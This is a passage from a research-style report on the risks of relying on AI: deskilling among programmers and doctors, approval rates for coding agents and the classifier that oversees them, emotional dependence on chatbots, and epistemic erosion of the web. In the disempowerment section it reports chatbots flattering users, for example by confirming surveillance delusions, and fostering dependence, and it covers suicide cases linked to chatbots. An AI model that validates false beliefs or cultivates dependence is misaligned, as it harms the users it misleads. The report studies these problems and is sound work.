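The experiment was too short to measure whether skills decay, but it offers some evidence on whether people will adapt. The seven advanced programmers caught 57 percent of the silent defects and the six beginners caught 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who delegate their programming risk losing programming skill, and in this small sample, familiarity with agents did not replace it. Feedback may help, however. After participants saw their results halfway through,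 their catch rate rose from 28 percent to 51 percent.

### Approval and interruption in real use

Anthropic published data in February 2026 on how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to the report's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

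Anthropic interprets the pattern among users as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention. Some of the change may also reflect preferences rather than growing trust. Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve every action, and people tend to adjust a product as they get to know it.

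The same figures fit a more worrying interpretation. Users interrupt when they notice a problem, so the interruption rate leaves out every problem they miss. Experienced users could be interrupting more often and still missing more errors. To tell the two interpretations apart, someone would have to plant known errors and count how many of them users catch.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that followed 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people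 at different points in a session, not from tracking individuals as they tired. The testers may also have been less careful because the code was not their own, although they knew that someone was evaluating them.

In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. This supports the more hopeful interpretation, since people who approve individual commands with little scrutiny still object to plans. Reviewing plans is probably a better use of limited attention. However, it offers little protection if the agent then does something the plan did not mention, and the developers in Mitchell's example assumed the agent would not do that.

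Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study. By those figures, replacing human approval with the classifier makes users safer. People who approve 97 percent of requests may already be getting little practice at judging them.

Auto mode still relies on people in the hardest cases. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code starts asking the user again. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users will therefore face fewer routine decisions, and a larger share of their remaining decisions will be difficult. They might be less fatigued and more attentive when they make those decisions, but they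 will have followed less of the work that led to them.

### Endoscopists in Poland

Medicine offers better evidence about lost skill because hospitals have for years counted what doctors find. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

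*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

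Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

This decline could also make trials overstate the benefit of AI. In the later period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent without it. A trial run only in those months would have shown AI raising detection by about three points, even though the same doctors had achieved 28.4 percent before they ever used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline in the comparison group may explain some of the benefit seen in earlier randomised trials. However, the difference between 25.3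 and 28.4 percent was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the Polish figures do not show that AI made care worse overall.

The results also do not prove that the endoscopists lost skill. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking for growths, so they could not rule out hurried examinations. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the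 highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

How much harm the decline did is uncertain too. The doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods, so they may have missed mostly smaller growths.

The journal published several letters in reply. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the endoscopists might have shifted their attention rather than simply lost a skill. A doctor who trusts AI to spot growths can concentrate on viewing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about each finding. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and suggested that doctors may wait for the machine's markings instead of searching for themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work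 was "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

### Later studies of endoscopists

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and so served as their own comparison. The trial was not randomised. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

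| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while using AI. Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial showed no lasting loss or gain in skill.

The two studies may not conflict. In Poland, endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas in Norway they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. That would be reassuring about permanent damage but less so about ordinary use, since most hospitals that buy a helpful system will keep it running, and their doctors will have been using it shortly before any failure.

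The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For experienced endoscopists, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The trial counted only larger polyps, so it would have missed a decline in the detection of small ones, which may be where the Polish decline occurred. The inexperienced doctors had many months to improve anyway, which could have hidden some deskilling.

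A three-year observational study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues found that endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called "a reassuring signal". But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same study, points out that endoscopists working without AI found more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those working with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was not randomized, so the gap could also reflect differences between the patients. If the suggestion is right, a hospital's adenoma detection rate could rise while its doctors got worse at finding the most dangerous growths.

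There is little evidence of deskilling from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. AI can also help people learn skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI showed them an expert's movements. Later, without the guidance, they outperformed a control group on six measures. Those trainees still made every stitch themselves, whereas polyp-detection software does part of the doctor's searching.

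### Radiation oncology: from "asymptomatic" to chronic

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to kill the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The researchers studied 42 oncologists, physicists, treatment planners and administrators at a North American hospital system, using 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants explained their thinking aloud as they worked.

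The system succeeded by the hospital's usual measures. Planning became 15 percent faster, the plans improved, and staff said they felt more confident. After a few months, however, some of them described worrying changes in their work. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Ehsan and colleagues call such changes "asymptomatic" because they do not show up in standard performance measures. They report that these effects became chronic harms over the year. Clinicians' manual skills declined, and some feared becoming bystanders in their own practice.

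The clinicians noticed the change even though it did not appear in the hospital's numbers. In Dissanayake's experiment, people were confident about code they had got wrong. These findings are compatible because a person can sense a general decline and still fail to recognise a particular mistake. Staff complaints may therefore be a useful early sign, even though reviewers' confidence in individual decisions is not.

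Ehsan's evidence is mainly what clinicians said and how they worked while researchers watched. It describes convincingly how losing skill might feel, but it does not establish how much worse the clinicians became at planning without AI. When staff raised concerns during the year, the researchers added a feature that showed who had changed a plan, when and why, so the study does not show what would have happened without it.

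### Gains that hospitals count and losses they may not

Any argument against using AI in medicine has to account for how it helps patients now. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it.

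This evidence is stronger than any from studies of deskilling so far. The Polish study was a before-and-after comparison with 19 doctors, and the follow-up study in Norway found no loss of skill. A hospital that refused AI because of deskilling would give up a measured benefit over a harm that is still uncertain.

Yet hospitals are more likely to measure the gain from AI than any loss of skill. The gain appears as soon as radiologists start using the system, and screening programmes already count the cancers detected. To find out whether the same radiologists read scans less well on their own after five years, a hospital would have to test them without the AI, and it has little reason to do so while the results are good. The lack of a measured loss is therefore weak evidence that radiologists have kept their skills.

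### When lost skill matters

Losing a skill is often harmless. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilot. Few people would be worse off if accountants forgot how to do long division. A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer, its user can borrow another if it breaks, and a rough estimate catches most typing mistakes. Deskilling does little damage when the machine is reliable across all the work it will be used for, or when its failures are minor and easy to notice without the lost skill.

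Losing a skill to AI becomes dangerous when people need that skill to notice the AI's failure or to take over afterwards. An endoscopist who no longer searches carefully will miss the growth that the AI misses. A programmer who can't follow the code can't tell whether an agent's repair has worked. The loss also matters more when it affects everyone at once. If one doctor is out of practice, a hospital can call a colleague, but that won't help if every colleague has relied on the same system for just as long. Van de Sande and colleagues conclude that shifting skills becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve what people need if the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

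They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, as Anthropic's vendor once did with its testers. An organisation that did this regularly would know how often its reviewers miss errors and could set a rate that would trigger a response. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

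If the Swedish results hold elsewhere, radiologists will miss more cancers when they practise reading scans without AI. Simulated cases avoid this problem, as does another of Mitchell's suggestions, having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A radiologist who did so would keep practising, the hospital would learn how well its staff read scans unaided, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. But this would take up radiologists' time, which is one of the things hospitals hope to save by using AI.

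## Emotional and practical reliance on chatbots

A hospital can test its radiologists on scans with known answers, but nobody can run a similar test on people who ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner, because that question has no agreed answer and no employer keeps the results. About 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal document that an OpenAI employee shared with The New York Times (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support or other help with their mental health (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*).

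These figures measure use, much of which may benefit people. Researchers have to examine the conversations or follow users over time to find harm.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of them also worked on Kulveit's paper about gradual disempowerment, but this study is about individual users. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

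Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could contribute to disempowerment in three ways:

- Reality distortion: the person comes to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- Value judgement distortion: the person knows what the forest is worth, but adopts the chatbot's view that economic needs should come first.
- Action distortion: the person wants to protect the forest, but submits a public comment written by the chatbot that does not express this.

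Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did after the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. Doctors have such potential over patients because they control prescriptions and explain illnesses, even if they never misuse that position. The researchers recorded actual disempowerment only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

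To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of potential. The stronger model also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, since "moderate" counts as a match for "severe", so the rates below are rough.

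Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and the other two forms were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three forms, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

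In the severe cases, Claude typically agreed with what the user already believed. It told some users that their claims of being watched were "CONFIRMED", and they went on to build more elaborate theories. Others asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Some very dependent users asked whether they should shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved people whose support from friends, family or professionals had collapsed.

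Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent, but no actual value judgement distortion. They regard these rates as lower bounds, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. They also rated each conversation separately, so they would have missed a user whose reliance grew over hundreds of unremarkable conversations, which is the case that worries Li and colleagues.

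### Why complaints do not raise the alarm

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues found that, for all three forms of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company that waited for complaints would therefore receive fewer about these conversations than about ordinary ones.

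In cases of actual disempowerment, users who had come to hold false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average where the signs of harm often included regret, as with messages that users wished they had not sent. Complaints can therefore reveal harms that users recognise, but a gradual harm may go unrecognised for years.

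High ratings could also make the problem worse if a company trained its models on them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering ones much, so this preference model did little to encourage or discourage them.

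### An apparent rise from 2024 to 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 rated conversations to track disempowerment potential from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

However, people choose which conversations to rate, and their reasons may have changed. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering, and the other 980 are mostly complaints about mistakes. If better models reduce the 980 to 490, the disempowering share rises from 2 percent to almost 4 percent with no increase in disempowering conversations. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling.

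Personal subjects also became more common, but that cannot explain the whole increase, because rates rose within the high-risk subjects too. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change caused by the new models alone should have appeared at once. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

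OpenAI has published estimates for ChatGPT that count people as well as messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these figures in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

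The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added up.

Small rates produce large numbers at this scale, but conversations and people must be counted separately. If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, then at their rate of 0.076 percent, 76,000 conversations a day would have severe reality distortion potential, or 532,000 a week. Those could come from 532,000 people who have one such conversation each, or from 76,000 people who have one every day. OpenAI's percentages apply to people, and 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025 is 1.2 million people.

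OpenAI warns that such rare signs are hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1 percent even if nobody was in trouble. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people will include many who are suicidal or psychotic. A rising rate would be more informative than a single estimate, but OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that weekly users had passed 900 million, but gave no new rates.

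### What the trials found

Experiments can give stronger evidence of cause and effect. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an early one, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never before studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

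At the end of a month-long trial, participants who had spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people than those who had spent less, even after accounting for their starting levels. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have driven the heavy use. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised a little less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

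In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's personality instead. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

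Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A company that trains its chatbot on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm personality after a month. The warmer versions also left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Across the whole trial, 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible early sign of dependence. The warmer versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people.

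This attachment did not measurably change people's health. The trial detected no difference between the effects of warm and cold versions on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed emotional subjects finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. This seems to be because the political conversations helped, not because the emotional ones did harm, but that explanation relies on comparison with a separate group that researchers had not assigned at random.

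*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

These experiments gave people a chatbot for a few minutes a day, so they provide little evidence about people who already rely on one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers blocked more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or two weeks.

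The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. Its members also saw more people in person, without spending less time on work. Some said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

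This study is the best evidence so far that ordinary, practical use of AI can displace human contact. However, participants knew whether AI was blocked and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may explain some of the effect. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer the most dependent users might have refused.

The benefit was greater for people who had held ChatGPT accounts longer, but did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. This pattern fits a harm that builds up over years better than one caused by long sessions, although people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

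Researchers have little evidence on what happens over longer periods. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained, intensive use was associated with lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and this difference accounted for most of the association. But the study was observational, and most of the original group did not return. A quarter of those who did had stopped using Character.AI, so heavy reliance does not always grow.

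### Deaths, lawsuits and laws

Companies and legislators have reacted much more visibly to individual deaths than to these averages. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT.

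On the day the Raine lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations. It listed planned fixes, including stronger safeguards in long conversations. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it promised to send some conversations that showed acute distress to a more careful model and to strengthen protections for teenagers. It introduced parental controls in September. In October, Character.AI said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

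California also passed a law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill about three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

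The deaths were triggering events even though nobody had yet proved in court what caused them, because each lawsuit had a named person and a written record of what the chatbot had told that person. A trial average doesn't provide either of these. Zhao's participants became slightly less lonely as a group, but none of them could know whether giving up AI had made the difference in their own case, so none would have had much evidence for a lawsuit.

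The response also followed the details of the cases. Protections for minors could not have helped Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that before her death she confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but it has focused on self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out a user's gradual withdrawal from friends.

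Evidence of average trends may have had some influence inside OpenAI. The company published its trial with MIT in March 2025. In August, a few weeks before the Raine lawsuit, it released GPT-5 and reported that the new model was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. In October, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in this area by about 80 percent. Some of this work began before the lawsuit, but the dates don't show how much of the rest would have happened without it.

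Researchers have also paid little attention to gradual dependence. For *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health. A keyword search will miss some papers, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that such harms are harder to identify than a violent image or a racist reply, and that companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

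SB 243 does less about dependence than an early version of the bill, which would have barred companion chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged. Legislators removed that provision. They had some reason for caution, because Zhao's trial was still a year away and Fang's could not show whether heavy use caused loneliness or loneliness caused heavy use. The deaths did not settle that question either, but they gave legislators a narrower problem that was easier to write rules for.

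SB 243 will also create a new indicator, because from July 2027 companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The number could rise because more users are in danger or because companies have become better at noticing them, and the law sets no level at which anyone must act. The count will also leave out users who have stopped asking their friends for advice but are not in crisis.

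## Shared knowledge on an internet filled by AI

Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes distort the beliefs of the people who talk to them. AI could also damage the knowledge that people share, even if nobody deceives anyone. For example, a programmer who asks a chatbot for help instead of posting on a public forum may get a better answer sooner, but the next person with the same problem will find nothing on the forum.

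Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this damage epistemic erosion and describe five ways in which it could happen:

- AI produces plausible material faster than people can check it.
- Imitations become harder to distinguish from authentic material.
- People turn to AI instead of human experts and institutions.
- AI tailors content to each person, so people have fewer facts in common.
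- People stop trying to tell true from false because it seems hopeless.

Each decision along the way may be sensible. For example, a newspaper short of money uses AI to cut costs, and a research institute uses it to publish faster. Eventually, checking a claim may take more effort than most readers are willing to make. Grey and Segerie's account is plausible but includes few measurements. They quote Anthony Aguirre on the share of new images, social media posts and videos made by humans: "I don't think it is a knowable number." Researchers have since produced several estimates for text on the web.

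### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through AI detectors. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human writing, so the researchers corrected for both, measuring the rate of wrong flags on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

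*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors, and found significant signs of AI in only 10 percent of English-language pages. Other studies have looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English-language websites from the Internet Archive. The marketing agency Graphite counts new articles that are mostly AI-written, and Search Engine Journal gives Graphite's figure for early 2026.

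| Estimate | What it covers | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |

Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English-only pages at 32.8 percent, more than three times Pew's figure, so the two estimates for the whole web are further apart than they look. Pew counted pages that AI had written or substantially edited and did not correct for the detector's errors. Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages. These choices probably explain much of the gap, and they could determine whether an alarm set at 20 percent is triggered.

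Signs of AI are more common on new pages than across the web as a whole, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. In Pew Research Center's latest sample, more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI, although Pew could find a publication date for only 10 to 15 percent of pages.

AI's share of the whole web can keep rising even when its share of new articles is steady. Suppose a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them by AI. AI's share of all pages rises from zero to 25 percent in five years. Graphite's estimate of AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent for more than a year. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presents this as a sign that the growth has levelled off, but AI's share of the whole web could still be rising.

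None of these figures measures what people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6 percent of pages on the most central sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The share was about 6 percent on US government and university domains. Search engines also seem to filter out some AI text. Graphite found in 2025 that people had written 86 percent of top-ranking pages on Google and 82 percent of the pages AI assistants cited, according to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*. But comparing these figures with the share for new articles exaggerates the filtering, since a top-ranking page may be ten years old.

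### More alike, but not measurably less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether AI text was changing the web in the ways people fear. They surveyed US adults about six possible effects, then looked for each effect in 33 monthly samples of new websites from August 2022 to May 2025. If AI text brought more errors, for example, months with more AI text should also have had more false statements.

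| Possible effect of AI text | Adults who expected it | Link to AI text in the samples |
|---|---|---|
| A more uniform writing style | 83% | Not significant |
| More false statements | 75% | Not significant |
| More artificially cheerful writing | 72% | Significant |
| Fewer links to sources | 70% | Not significant |
| A narrower range of ideas | 61% | Significant |
| Longer text with less content | 61% | Not significant |

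AI websites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were. But the absolute difference is small. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.070 for AI sites and 0.053 for the rest, so two AI sites picked at random still have little in common. AI sites may also resemble each other because companies use AI mostly for certain kinds of page. The experiment that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people writing with ChatGPT avoids this problem, and it also found that their essays were more alike.

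The results on accuracy are reassuring, but 33 months of data could easily miss a weak effect. The samples also end in May 2025, and they cannot be used to test Grey and Segerie's worry about people losing a shared set of facts, because an archive of public websites leaves out what a chatbot tells each user in private.

The survey shows that people think falsehoods are spreading faster than the evidence indicates. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that this belief could itself do damage if people begin to discount everything they read online. That would be a form of the helplessness that Grey and Segerie describe, but a survey of beliefs can't show whether anyone has stopped checking facts.

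Individual writers can already come under suspicion of using AI. In October 2026, days after awarding its prize, the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review because an AI detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case. Researchers can correct a detector's average error across millions of pages, but a prize committee cannot use that correction to determine whether the detector is right about one story.

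### Fewer questions in public

Programmers have been sharing less of what they know on Stack Overflow, a website where they answer one another's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) puts the decline at 25 percent. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite strong evidence that people are asking AI instead. They also cite a study that found people were reading and writing fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This suggests that AI is the cause, since a general loss of interest in Wikipedia would have affected other subjects as well.

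A decline in posts harms hardly anyone if people have only stopped asking questions that the site has already answered, but more knowledge is lost if experienced programmers stop writing up solutions to new problems. Acemoglu and colleagues say only that the site is "arguably" producing less new knowledge.

### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of what could happen next. It rests on these assumptions:

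- A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.
- The same effort produces both. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs one system and learns something that could help others.
- People ignore their own contribution to general knowledge when they decide how hard to work, because each contribution is tiny and mostly benefits others.
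- AI agents give accurate advice about the particular case but add nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Better AI advice gives people less reason to work things out for themselves, so they add less to general knowledge. As general knowledge shrinks, learning about one's own case becomes less useful, and people put in even less effort. In the model, the stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

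next stock = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (current stock + new knowledge) + rate of change in the world)

Suppose the stock of shared knowledge is 5 and the rate of change is 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If people add 5, the total reaches 10, and obsolescence brings it back to 5. If AI advice leads people to add only 3, the stock falls to about 4.4, and if they keep adding 3, it eventually settles near 4.2. But they might add even less, because a smaller stock makes their effort less worthwhile.

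Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward would cut effort by about 34 percent. Below 4, knowledge in the model settles at a lower level. Above 4, there is a tipping point, and a society whose stock of knowledge falls below it will gradually lose all of that knowledge. Better AI raises the tipping point, and if AI becomes accurate enough, no starting stock is large enough to prevent the collapse.

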